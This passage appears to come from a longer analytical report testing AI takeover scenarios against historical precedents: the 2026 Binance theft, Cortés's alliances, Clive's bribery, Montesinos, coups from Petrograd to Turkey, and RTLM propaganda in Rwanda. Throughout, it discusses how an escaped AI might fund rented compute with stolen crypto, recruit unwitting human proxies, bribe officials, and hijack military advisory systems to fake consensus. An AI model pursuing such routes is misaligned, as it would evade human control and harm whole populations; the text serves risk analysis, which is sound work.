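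Cryptocurrency thieves do not need couriers. Suspected North Korean hackers caused more than $13 billion in losses between 2021 and 2026, according to figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis in Greig (2026), *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. The average reported loss per attack rose from $50 million to $185 million over the same period. The FBI blames a group called TraderTraitor for stealing $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025 and about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange, on 29 October 2026. North Korea denies the Binance theft.

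That theft took five months to prepare. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) and *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) both draw on the report Binance published on 3 November. In June an engineer on the team that ran Binance's wallets, the accounts that hold its coins, clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his passwords, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

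In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director at a fictitious company wrote to him on a real recruitment site, and a supposed personnel officer and chief executive then interviewed him. The attackers also shared a social media account full of personal photographs and videos to win his trust. Constantin reports that the chief executive appeared on a video call, while Landymore describes a follow-up interview by text. The engineer then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet developers. Nine days later they ran a malicious script with stolen credentials and, within four minutes, emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP before moving on to bitcoin and other assets.

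People disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance hack. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the novelty was that the victim had an AI the attackers could use. They did everything else by familiar means, he said, and "none of it required a model". Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, blamed AI more broadly, telling Yahoo Finance that it makes hacking much easier, in an interview relayed by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Landymore wonders whether the attackers generated the photographs with AI but offers no evidence. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, treats AI mainly as a reason to expect worse thefts soon.

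Segal's version fits the reported sequence of events better. Zhao was speaking about hacking in general, and a founder has some reason to prefer an explanation that applies to every company over one about his own company's permissions. Segal has an interest too, since Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity on video calls. If Segal is right, the theft is also a better precedent for takeover, because people with ordinary hacking skills, patience and a false company were able to take $6.3 billion from a distance, and an AI would only need to match them. The hijacked tool also raises a possibility mostly missing from the older scenarios, that an attacker may find a capable AI already inside the target, with access to its systems.

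The Binance theft matches the scenario because the attackers worked entirely through a network, and the only person they are known to have dealt with at length was someone they were deceiving. Segal notes that such a person has a motive to keep quiet, because reporting the malware means telling an employer about an interview for another job. An escaped AI would at first lack two advantages the attackers had, which were a government that apparently would not hand them over and established buyers for stolen coins. The researcher Michael Barnhart told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes what it steals to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage, so that the launderers bear the risk if somebody freezes the funds.

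### Whether stolen money stays usable

Critics of the takeover scenarios argue that governments could easily stop an AI that depends on money by freezing its accounts and blocking its transfers. The Binance case tests this argument well because the victim noticed at once, the police knew which wallets to watch, and a public ledger showed every transfer. The US Secret Service says it began working with the industry to freeze coins within minutes.

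By 3 November the defenders had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of the total. ABC News' *US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for nine days later, more than $2.7 billion, and reports that a court had authorized the seizure or restraint of $1.2 billion of it. The thieves or their launderers moved the rest with programs that ran almost unattended. The analysis firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, with a new wallet every 25 seconds. Its co-founder Tom Robinson thought this was ordinary automation supervised by humans, not the work of an AI agent.

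On 22 November another $2.35 billion still sat in wallets linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Subtracting both sums from $6.3 billion leaves about $1.1 billion that had gone further. About $149 million of the stolen bitcoin had entered coinjoins, transactions that mix many people's coins so that observers cannot tell whose are whose. The objection is therefore right about most of the money, at least for the first month, but an AI might not need most of it. At $3 per GPU per hour, renting the 2,000 GPUs in the Sable story would cost about $53 million a year, or roughly 5 percent of the $1.1 billion.

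Freezing funds might work better at a later stage. A thief can wait years to spend stolen cryptocurrency, and North Korea seems willing to. But an AI that rents the computers it runs on has bills every month, and each payment gives investigators a company to question and a machine to shut down. The human thieves didn't face this risk because they didn't need rented computers to think.

An AI might also earn its money lawfully. *Superintelligence FAQ* (Alexander, 2016) gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who published a design on an internet forum and became a multibillionaire. Nakamoto is a close parallel to an AI without a body, because collaborators knew only a name and a writing style. More than fifteen years later, nobody has established who Nakamoto was, or whether the name belonged to one person or several. Nakamoto earned most of the coins after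 Bitcoin's public release in January 2009, not before it as Alexander writes, by running software that anyone could download but hardly anyone used at the time.

Nakamoto's fortune is a precedent for getting rich remotely and anonymously, without starting capital. It is much weaker evidence about using the money, since almost none of Nakamoto's presumed coins have ever moved. The fortune also took years to become valuable. A patient AI might follow such a route, but Gwern's Clippy could not have waited, because it thought its makers might be about to catch it.

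All three cases are well documented. Reis wrote a self-congratulatory book about his fraud while he awaited trial, Binance published a detailed account of how it lost its money, and Nakamoto's messages are public. Even an AI that could do little more than reproduce plans from its training, as LeCun says of current agents, would have these available.

### Proxies

The largest claim about proxies concerns the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors for the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, so roughly one in a hundred of his soldiers was Spanish.

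Kokotajlo used the case of Cortés to argue that an AI starting with almost nothing would not have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. Cortés never gained that kind of superiority. His weapons were better than his opponents' but not overwhelmingly so, he knew little about the country, and his own side was divided. The Spanish governor in Cuba even sent a larger force to arrest him, which Cortés defeated and absorbed into his army. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk Kokotajlo gave later in 2020, described conquest as a kind of diplomacy. A conqueror persuades people to obey by looking like the claimant whom others will also obey, wins a small fight, gains allies from it, and uses them in the next one. On this account, an AI could begin with a slight advantage and grow stronger by recruiting allies.

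Other readers replied that the conquests were mainly caused by disease. Smallpox and other infections from Europe killed perhaps 90 percent or more of the people in the Americas over time. In Peru an epidemic killed the Inca emperor and his heir, which led to the civil war that Francisco Pizarro found when he arrived in 1532. They added that Africans already had immunity to these diseases, and that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century. If this is right, the conquests are better evidence of the effects of pandemics than of the effects of cunning.

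Kokotajlo defends his argument by noting that Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, fought people who had the same immunity as his own men. He adds that even if disease removed 90 percent of the Aztecs' strength, a force that could beat an enemy 10,000 times its size could still beat one 1,000 times its size, which would be remarkable. Critics replied that a state that loses nine people in ten also loses its commanders, harvests and ability to act as a state, so its strength falls by far more than nine-tenths. They also pointed out that Afonso mostly took trading ports and did not conquer whole civilisations. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew it after reading three long histories of the subject.

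The dispute over disease matters less for explaining how Cortés recruited allies than for explaining how he won. The city-state of Tlaxcala, his most important ally, joined him in September 1519, before smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, so disease can't explain why the alliance formed. It may well explain why the alliance won, although much of the population loss that the critics cite came after Tenochtitlan had fallen.

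Local disorder explains Cortés's alliances better than his powers of persuasion do. Many of Mexico's peoples hated one another and were looking for partners against the strongest power in the region. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for generations and saw themselves as recruiting Cortés. After the war, the Spanish governed largely through local nobles and existing tribute systems, and Tlaxcala kept a favoured status. An AI would need to find a similar quarrel, as in two of the scenarios, where Agent-5 and Clymer's U3 exploit the rivalry between the United States and China.

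Successful conquerors are also a biased sample of those who tried. When a listener asked about conquistadors who had failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the coast, led one of them. He landed in Florida in 1528 with some 300 men, four of whom survived to reach Mexico. Cortés's conquest shows that growth by alliance is possible, but it is little evidence of how likely it is.

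Cortés's alliance with the Tlaxcalans is a partial match for an AI recruiting human allies. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés before they joined him, and saw what steel, horses and gunpowder could do. He later held the Aztec emperor hostage in the emperor's own palace, and he could also claim to speak for a distant king. An AI on a rented server has no soldiers to show a doubtful ally, but it could offer other things, such as money or military software, that would let the ally test its usefulness.

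Two modern cases are much smaller and closer to what the scenarios describe. On 13 February 2017, at Kuala Lumpur airport, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, and he died soon afterwards. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they thought they were filming a prank for a video show. Men they took for producers had paid them to play similar tricks on strangers in public places. Four North Korean suspects flew out of Malaysia that day. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah in March 2019. Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser offence and went home that May.

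If the women were telling the truth, people can carry out a killing without knowing it, provided someone has broken it into harmless-looking parts and rehearsed them. Several scenarios depend on this, including Clymer's and the Sable story, in which laboratory staff make a weapon without knowing it. The Malaysian case is only a partial match. The organisers recruited and coached the women in person, and although the deception could be done over the internet, somebody had to bring a banned chemical weapon to the airport and put it on the women's hands.

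The online recruitment of saboteurs in Europe since 2022 removes most of that difference. People working for Russia have used the messaging app Telegram to offer strangers small sums for small jobs. In December 2023 a court in Lublin convicted 14 people from Ukraine, Belarus and Russia of working for such a network in Poland. Its recruits put up propaganda, and some later hid cameras beside railway lines that carried aid to Ukraine. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to an east London warehouse that held satellite equipment bound for Ukraine, causing about £1 million of damage. Their organiser, a young British drug dealer named Dylan Earl, took instructions over Telegram from a contact linked to the Russian mercenary group Wagner. In October 2025 a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

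This is a match for hiring people, and probably the best one in the section. Recruits knew the person giving orders only as a name on a screen, they found further recruits, and the police never arrested the handler. An AI would need only a messaging account and a way to pay, and one online marketplace already lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. The cases also show that such an employer gets mostly young, careless recruits who are short of money, and the police caught many of them quickly. They could burn a warehouse, but running a virology laboratory requires trained people who ask questions and whose colleagues notice when they are absent.

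### Bribery

In June 1757 Robert Clive of the British East India Company met the army of the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, near the village of Plassey. Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against an army that historians usually put at around 50,000. But Mir Jafar, to whom Clive had secretly promised the throne, commanded a large part of that army. His troops stood aside, and Siraj ud-Daulah fled. The Company gained about £2.5 million, and Clive gained £234,000.

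The bribe cost Clive almost nothing in advance, since the money came from the treasury he was helping to capture. He also did not intend to keep all his promises. A merchant called Omichund, who had helped to arrange the plot, threatened to reveal it unless he received a large share of the proceeds. Clive had two treaties drawn up and showed Omichund the false one, which included the share and carried a forged signature of the British admiral. An AI with few resources could make offers of this kind, as Karnofsky's AIs do when they promise their allies better treatment after the AIs win.

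Clive's army made the offer believable. He had recaptured Calcutta earlier in the year, so Mir Jafar had reason to think that Clive might win and that refusing might be dangerous. Mir Jafar was also an ambitious general with a grievance, and the plot against his ruler involved some of Bengal's richest bankers. Plassey is a partial match because a promise of a throne is worth little from someone with no visible means of delivering it.

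Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's secret police in the 1990s and, in President Alberto Fujimori's name, most of the rest of the government, without needing to win a battle. He bribed judges, politicians and the owners of news media, made many of them sign contracts, and kept careful records. Zuckerman (2004) notes in *How to Subvert a Democracy* that he required receipts. After the regime fell, economists could use these papers to see how much he had paid for different people's cooperation, information they almost never have about corruption.

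McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used the size of Montesinos's bribes to measure how much each democratic safeguard had stood in his way. They reasoned that a briber pays most to the people who could do him the most harm. Montesinos paid the owner of a television channel about 100 times what he paid a judge or a politician. He paid five times as much for a single channel as for all the opposition politicians combined. Judges received between one and a half and four times their official salaries, according to a passage quoted in Infospigot's *Monetizing Democracy*. One station's contract gave Montesinos direct control over its daily newscasts.

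The economists attribute part of the difference to wealth, since a few thousand dollars a month means much more to a judge than to the rich owner of a television station. But they argue that television also differs from the other safeguards because it can inform everyone at once. A single honest broadcaster can expose what all the bribed ones conceal. That happened in September 2000, when a small cable channel that Montesinos had not bought showed a video he had recorded of himself handing cash to a congressman. Within days Fujimori announced new elections, and Montesinos soon fled the country.

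Montesinos is the closest human counterpart to Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, an adviser who governs through officials while somebody else holds the title. He did this for a decade. The match is only partial. He had public money for bribes and an intelligence service that could ruin anyone who refused them. An AI could record its conversations more thoroughly than he did and threaten to publish them, but at the start it would have no police force and no president's authority to use. Agent-5 has something like both, because the company and the government have already invited it in.

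An AI outside any institution would have to bribe people the way criminals do. In May 2025 the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid customer-support workers outside the United States to copy customers' data, then demanded $20 million in exchange for keeping quiet. Coinbase refused and estimated that the incident would cost it between $180 million and $400 million. The case is a precedent for bribing junior staff remotely, but bribing a support worker for data is very different from bribing a general.

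### Loyalty without a body

Critics of the takeover scenarios argue that Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler shaped the world mainly by persuading great numbers of people to follow them, rather than through intelligence. These leaders relied on personal presence, oratory and a record of success, and in the critics' view an AI that communicates through text or video would struggle to inspire the same devotion. An AI that relied on a human front man would depend on that person for everyone else's loyalty, and one that relied on payments and threats would be using tools that famous leaders treated as secondary.

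Alexander draws the opposite conclusion from the same example. Hitler took over much of a continent with a human brain and a talent for understanding people's prejudices. Alexander argues that persuasion is a skill like any other, so there is no reason to expect a mind far more intelligent than ours to be worse at it. He therefore treats Hitler as a lower bound on how dangerous a superintelligent persuader could be, and Nakamoto as a lower bound for a superintelligent programmer with internet access.

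In March 1815 Napoleon, back from exile with about a thousand men, met a regiment near Grenoble that had orders to stop him. He walked up to the soldiers and invited them to shoot their emperor, and they joined him. A message on a screen probably wouldn't have had that effect, so the critics have a point here. But the soldiers were also responding to years of victories under his command, and an AI with no such history would have trouble even if it had a body.

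Hitler is a poor lower bound for a different reason. The Nazi party won 2.6 percent of the vote in May 1928 and 37.3 percent in July 1932. Germany had changed more than he had in those four years, because the Depression had put millions out of work. His results therefore reflect both his skill and an unusually favourable situation, and a better persuader in a calmer country might do worse. The 1932 result also weakens the case that personal presence matters, because most of the nearly 14 million people who voted for the party can never have been in a room with him.

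How an AI would learn to manipulate people is easier to explain than critics suggest. Language models train on vast amounts of text in which people persuade one another, then talk with very large numbers of users, and researchers have begun to measure in experiments how persuasive the models are. It is less clear whether skill at changing someone's mind in a conversation carries over to commanding people who face prison or death. No case in this section settles that question, but some show what keeps proxies obedient when their personal bond with the person directing them is weak.

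In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed a large part of his force. He retreated with his wounded to Tlaxcala, where the Tlaxcalans could have destroyed what remained of it, and some of their leaders wanted to. They kept to the alliance because they still feared the Aztecs more and because he agreed to generous terms, which the Spanish later broke. That kind of loyalty depends on a shared enemy, and an AI could in principle exploit it without a physical presence. Payment secures loyalty less reliably. Earl pleaded guilty, and the politicians Montesinos had bribed in Peru were little use to him once the video was on television.

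Front men are a danger to the plotters who rely on them, though human plotters have sometimes managed that danger. Fujimori tried to save himself by abandoning Montesinos, who had no force of his own to stop him. The East India Company found Mir Jafar unsatisfactory as a ruler and removed him in 1760. His successor, Mir Qasim, was worse and went to war with the Company, which then put Mir Jafar back on the throne. The Company could recover from these mistakes because it had an army in Bengal. An AI that governed through people would be in Montesinos's position until it had a way to enforce its orders without them.

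## Historical cases of propaganda and seized infrastructure

A single television channel turned Peru against Montesinos. Coup plotters are usually in a different position, with some soldiers but far fewer than the government has on paper. They win when the rest of the army stays out of it, and controlling communications is one of the main ways to keep it out. In the takeover scenarios, an AI makes similar moves when it forges military orders, takes over the news or gains control of factories and power supplies.

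### How a small force becomes a government

In his 1931 book *Technique du coup d'état*, the Italian journalist Curzio Malaparte argued that a small trained team could bring down a modern state by ignoring parliament and the ministries and seizing technical services such as power stations, railways, telephone exchanges and telegraph offices. His main example was the Bolshevik seizure of Petrograd, then the Russian capital, in 1917. According to Malaparte, Leon Trotsky had about a thousand picked men who had rehearsed unnoticed in the streets. He thought the technique would work in any country, whatever its politics. If he was right, Petrograd would be a strong precedent for an AI takeover, because an AI might have great technical skill but no popular support.

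The events fit only part of this account. In early November 1917 (late October in the Russian calendar of the time), Alexander Kerensky's Provisional Government nominally commanded a garrison of at least 150,000 men, but it had already lost control of most of them. A committee of the Petrograd soviet, the city's elected council of workers and soldiers, had told the garrison to obey only orders the committee had approved. The Bolsheviks controlled the committee, and most regiments accepted its representatives. On the evening of 6 November, one of these representatives took over the central telegraph office without a shot being fired. Reportedly none of the office's 3,000 employees was a Bolshevik, but the soldiers guarding it sided with the soviet.

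Overnight the committee's forces occupied railway stations, the post office and a power station. In the morning they took the State Bank and the telephone exchange, where they cut most of the lines to the Winter Palace, the seat of the government. At ten o'clock Lenin announced that the government had fallen, although the ministers were still in the palace and were not arrested until about two the next morning. By then the units had heard that the government had fallen, and few were willing to defend it.

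Trotsky ridiculed Malaparte's book in a lecture in Copenhagen in 1932, and he was right on the main point. The Bolsheviks took the technical services easily because they had spent months winning over the soldiers who guarded them. Seizing the telegraph office helped them turn the support they already had into a government within a day.

The strategist Edward Luttwak shared Malaparte's interest in technique but not the idea that outsiders could use it. In *Coup d'État* (1968), plotters take over a small but critical part of the state and use it to cut the government off from the rest. In the preface to the 2016 edition, he describes guns as "an aid to persuasion" and observes that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use them much. The plotters mostly need to persuade other officers.

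### Why officers join the side they expect to win

In his 2014 book *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh explains how that persuasion works, drawing on interviews with participants in Ghana's many coups. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. An officer who hears that a coup has begun can't easily tell whether it will succeed, and, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses, picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Most officers also want to avoid a civil war inside their own army. They therefore try to guess which side the others will take.

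Expectations of success can matter more than sympathy for the plotters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an officer gains 1 point by joining a coup that succeeds and loses 10 by joining one that fails. An officer who stays loyal loses nothing if the coup fails and 5 points if it succeeds. If *p* is the chance of success, joining is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) and loyalty is worth −5*p*, so the officer should join when *p* is above 62.5 percent. An officer who likes the plotters' aims, and would gain 5 points instead of 1 from their victory, should join when *p* is above 50 percent, a difference of only 12.5 percentage points. A convincing broadcast that raises everyone's estimate of *p* from 20 to 80 percent brings in both officers, and their joining makes the new estimate accurate.

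The broadcast has to be public because each officer must know that the others have heard the message, and that they know everyone else has heard it too. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* points out that Singh is drawing on the idea of common knowledge. A hundred private telephone calls with the same message would not have the same effect, because nobody who received one could be sure about the other ninety-nine. This is why plotters so often went to the radio station before parliament. Singh calls the process "making a fact". War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* compares it to a hesitant politician joining the winning side once convinced that the vote is settled.

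### The record of attempts

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, found 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, of which 227, or 49.7 percent, succeeded. They counted an attempt as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days. Outside Europe, the success rate ranged only from 46 percent in the Middle East to 56 percent in Asia. In Europe, four of twelve attempts succeeded. *Coups and regimes* uses a later version of the list, which has 491 attempts and 245 successes, nearly the same share. Powell and Thyne still update the list, and they tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

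A success rate of one half is very high for a crime that often carries the death penalty, but a randomly chosen plotter wouldn't necessarily have an even chance. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk of execution, so the rate mostly reflects how much risk they will accept rather than how well governments can defend themselves. An AI that feared discovery, like Gwern's Clippy, might have to act much earlier than a colonel who could wait, and its odds would then be worse.

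Powell and Thyne's definition is a bigger problem for the comparison, because it covers only attempts by the armed forces or other members of the state's elite and excludes rebels, foreign armies and mercenaries. All 457 attempts therefore began with people who already worked for the government they were trying to overthrow. An AI on a rented server doesn't belong to that group, so the 50 percent figure has no bearing on its chances. Agent-5, which advises generals and cabinet officials in *AI 2027*, is much closer to that group.

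Position within the group also matters. In Singh's own list of some 470 attempts between 1950 and 2000, those led by the most senior officers succeeded about two times in three, those from the middle ranks about two times in five, and those by junior officers and enlisted men less than one time in three. Australian Outlook highlights this link between rank and success as one of the findings behind the coordination theory. A chief of staff can call the other commanders to a meeting and tell them that the matter is decided, and they will tend to believe it because of who is speaking. A sergeant has to capture a transmitter first, and even then listeners may doubt him because of his low rank.

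Numbers help much less than rank. In Capozza's model, influence over the outcome comes from arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and additional people without any of these add nothing. This makes the takeover scenario that relies on hundreds of millions of AI copies less plausible, at least at this step. The copies could do a lot of useful work, but the commander of a tank regiment would have no more reason to obey a million of them than to obey one.

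### What happens when rival channels stay open

On 19 August 1991, a group of Soviet officials announced that President Mikhail Gorbachev was ill and that they were taking over. Their position should have been unusually strong. The group included the vice-president, the prime minister, the ministers of defence and the interior, and the head of the KGB. They had cut the telephone lines at Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea, they controlled state television, and they sent hundreds of tanks into Moscow.

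The plotters of the August 1991 Soviet coup did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, or cut off the parliament building from which he organised the resistance. Its telephones and fax machines kept working, and an independent Moscow radio station returned to the air between shutdowns. Yeltsin climbed onto a tank outside and denounced the coup, and that evening the state television news, which the plotters supposedly controlled, showed him doing it. Viewers had also seen the vice-president's hands shake at the plotters' press conference. Officers now had good reason to doubt that the matter was settled. The KGB's special forces declined to storm the parliament, and the coup collapsed on 21 August. Gorbachev had been out of power for only three days, so Powell and Thyne list the attempt as a failure.

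The Turkish coup attempt of 15 July 2016 failed in a similar way, though the equipment was much newer. Soldiers closed the bridges over the Bosphorus in Istanbul and forced a newsreader on the state channel to announce that the military had taken control. But private channels were still broadcasting. Shortly after midnight, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on one of them by video call, on a phone the presenter held up to the camera, and asked people to go out into the streets. Mosques repeated the appeal over their loudspeakers. The commander of the army in Istanbul told viewers that only a small group was involved. The attempt was over by the next day, after about 250 civilians and people on the government's side had been killed. It was the country's sixth coup attempt since 1960 and the third to fail, according to Quartz's *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful*.

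The Turkish military later said that about 8,600 of its personnel had taken part in the 2016 coup attempt. Jerry Rawlings reportedly seized power in Ghana in 1981 with ten soldiers, although he was a former head of state whom most of the army knew and many soldiers admired. The comparison supports Singh's theory, since the larger force failed to control what the rest of the army heard. It isn't conclusive, because the Turkish plotters also faced an elected president with a mass following and a police force willing to fight.

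In both failures, a prominent opponent also remained free. Commandos reached Erdoğan's hotel after he had left. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, examined coups between 1950 and 2017 and found that plotters who captured the sitting leader were more likely to succeed. An AI would need soldiers or machines to capture its opponents.

Luttwak concedes that the radio station has lost its value. Even a small country may now have a dozen broadcasters, and people get much of their news through social media. An AI could exploit this by sending each officer a different message in a familiar voice, but private messages do not create common knowledge, and an officer who knows that voices can be faked will want to check. As long as one trusted channel stays open, the real commander can use it to deny the order.

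Using communications to win a coup is therefore a partial precedent for what an escaped AI could do. The AI could interrupt or imitate broadcasts from a distance, but announcements in the historical cases carried more weight because the people making them held ranks and commanded troops.

### What AI-enabled coups would change

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the fullest use of this history in writing about AI. Their paper, *AI-Enabled Coups*, is about how a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company might use AI systems to seize a country. They think the risk exists even if developers succeed in making AI do exactly what they want, because it might then serve one ambitious person. They add that a plotter who unknowingly relied on disloyal AI systems might seize power and then lose it to the AI.

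Davidson and colleagues conclude from the record that a coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers. Coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots that replaced soldiers would remove this safeguard if they obeyed one person, were secretly loyal to their developer, or were hacked. The plotter would not need to control all of them. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have sufficed in the past when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Their examples are coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten in Ghana.

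The Gabon case is weaker evidence than it looks. The coup took place in February 1964, not in 1963 as stated in the paper, and French troops flew in and restored President Léon M'Ba within about two days. It therefore counts as a failure under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule. The case still supports the claim that 150 men can capture a president, but the plotters lost because they couldn't influence a force based outside the country. An AI that took over one government would face the same problem with all the others.

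Davidson and colleagues also apply the coordination argument to a hypothetical army, most of which relies on the same AI system for advice. A few officers hack the system, and it tells every commander at once that the coup has broad support and is already decided. This would recreate the single national radio station that Luttwak thinks has disappeared, with the advantage that each listener could ask it questions. It has no precedent, because no army has ever taken its advice from one source, but it would work in the same way as Lenin's premature announcement. A misaligned AI advising the army could send the same message without being hacked.

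Rulers who fear coups have long maintained several armed forces and several spy services that do not talk to each other, so that no single commander can monopolise force, as Luttwak describes. South Korea did the opposite in 1977, when it merged three military security agencies into one under American pressure. Two years later the commander of the merged agency, Chun Doo-hwan, used it to seize power after the president's assassination. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI systems from several independent developers, for much the same reason that rulers divide their forces. This defence fails in the scenarios where rival AIs strike a bargain.

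### Plots that nobody remembers

At dawn on 1 December 1924, about 300 communists with Soviet support attacked barracks, government buildings, railway stations and communications offices in Tallinn. Their plan closely resembled the Petrograd seizure that Malaparte would later admire, but the army stayed loyal and put the rising down within hours. Few people outside Estonia remember this failure, and anyone who knows only about Petrograd is likely to overestimate how reliably the technique works.

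Data on coups correct this bias only in part, because a plot has to become visible before anyone can count it. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, since governments often invent them as an excuse for arrests. In checking earlier lists, they discarded 167 supposed coups because nobody had openly tried to seize power, and 171 because they could find no evidence of the event. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* counts more kinds of event and records 1,161, including 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts. Successful coups make up 41 percent of all recorded events and 54 percent of the coups that plotters launched. Even this wider list omits conspiracies that ended because someone lost their nerve and kept quiet about it.

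*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum essay about AI and human proxies, starts from the view that there is something like an efficient market for power, in which people notice and resist anyone who gains too much of it. It argues that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon succeeded anyway, so an AI could help a similar person do the same. The essay acknowledges that most people with such ambitions fail, and that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance. But it argues that an AI could also wait, support many ambitious people at once, and put more effort into those who made progress.

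The portfolio idea is a good answer to the objection that success depends on luck. If each protégé had a one in fifty chance of success, an AI with a hundred of them would have an 87 percent chance that at least one succeeded, provided that their outcomes were independent. They probably would not be, because if the first protégé confessed to taking instructions from a machine, the police would start looking for the others, and the AI might not get another chance. Lenin did get another chance after the government cracked down on the Bolsheviks in July 1917, following an armed demonstration. He escaped to Finland and tried again in the autumn.

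It is similarly uncertain how useful it is to read about coups. Luttwak's handbook has appeared in some twenty languages, so a model could certainly have trained on it or on the many discussions of it. He reports that plotters in the Philippines used it in two successive coups. The earliest user he can confirm was Mohammad Oufkir, Morocco's defence minister and the most powerful man in the country after the king. On 16 August 1972 fighter jets, apparently on Oufkir's orders, shot at the king's airliner but failed to bring it down. Oufkir was dead by the end of the day, and searchers found a heavily annotated copy of the book on his desk. Security officials from more than one country have told Luttwak that they used it to plan their defences. A text on how to seize power thus helps defenders as well as plotters, and Oufkir's failure shows that it may be of little help even to a plotter with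 military aircraft.

### A measured effect of propaganda

Propaganda in the scenarios usually serves a less immediate purpose than a coup broadcast. The AI uses it to make people distrust its opponents, fight each other, or accept its growing role. Most historical claims about such campaigns are hard to evaluate because regimes with strong propaganda usually also have strong police forces. Rwanda is a rare case in which a researcher could separate the effects of the two.

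In 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the murder of at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, RTLM, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and sometimes named people to be killed. Rwanda is extremely hilly, so whether a village could receive RTLM depended largely on which hills stood between it and the transmitters. This had little to do with how violent its people were likely to be. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, therefore calculated reception for more than a thousand villages and compared it with the number of people later prosecuted there for violent crimes committed during the genocide.

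Participation in the violence was 12 to 13 percent higher in villages where coverage was one standard deviation better, which is roughly the typical difference between villages. Militia participation also rose in villages whose neighbours had good reception. This indirect effect accounted for some 16,000 additional militia members and accomplices, compared with 6,000 from direct exposure. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 of the 509,000 prosecuted people, or 10 percent, to the station. Rwanda's other national station did not broadcast such extreme propaganda, and its reception had no effect on violence. This suggests that the effect came from the content rather than the presence of a radio signal.

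Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, raises the main challenge to the study, which is that it measures where people could receive the station, not who listened. Reception was poor almost everywhere. The median village had it in only a tenth of its area, and only 104 of 1,065 villages had it in at least half. Danning then tested whether the radio data helped the statistical model predict violence in villages left out of its estimates, and found that they did not. He also notes that researchers in most other studies had struggled to find a significant effect.

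This is a serious criticism, but it doesn't refute the result. An effect can be real and still fail to improve predictions if it explains only a small part of the differences between villages, and Danning concedes in FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence* that he has not shown that the broadcasts did nothing. Measuring reception instead of listening would also normally make an effect look smaller, unless reception was correlated with something else that encouraged violence. The 10 percent figure is best read as one careful estimate with a wide margin of error.

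If the estimate is roughly right, about nine in ten perpetrators would have taken part without RTLM, although the station had been preparing its listeners for months. Scott Straus, who interviewed many of the killers, argues that the broadcasts became significant only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II* describes this argument as compatible with the statistics. Yanagizawa-Drott's explanation also supports this view. The station told listeners that the authorities wanted Tutsi dead and would not punish the killers or make looters return what they took. An earlier version of the study, *Propaganda and Conflict* (2012), included a model in which broadcasts increase violence partly by helping people coordinate, as they do in Singh's account of coups.

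Rwanda is a partial match for an AI takeover. An AI could produce endless inflammatory broadcasts and tailor them to each listener, which the radio station RTLM could not. But RTLM's most effective message may have been a promise of impunity, and people believed it because the new government and its militias backed the station. An AI with no government behind it could forge such a promise, but people would soon find out whether the police kept it.

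### Disrupting a system and running it

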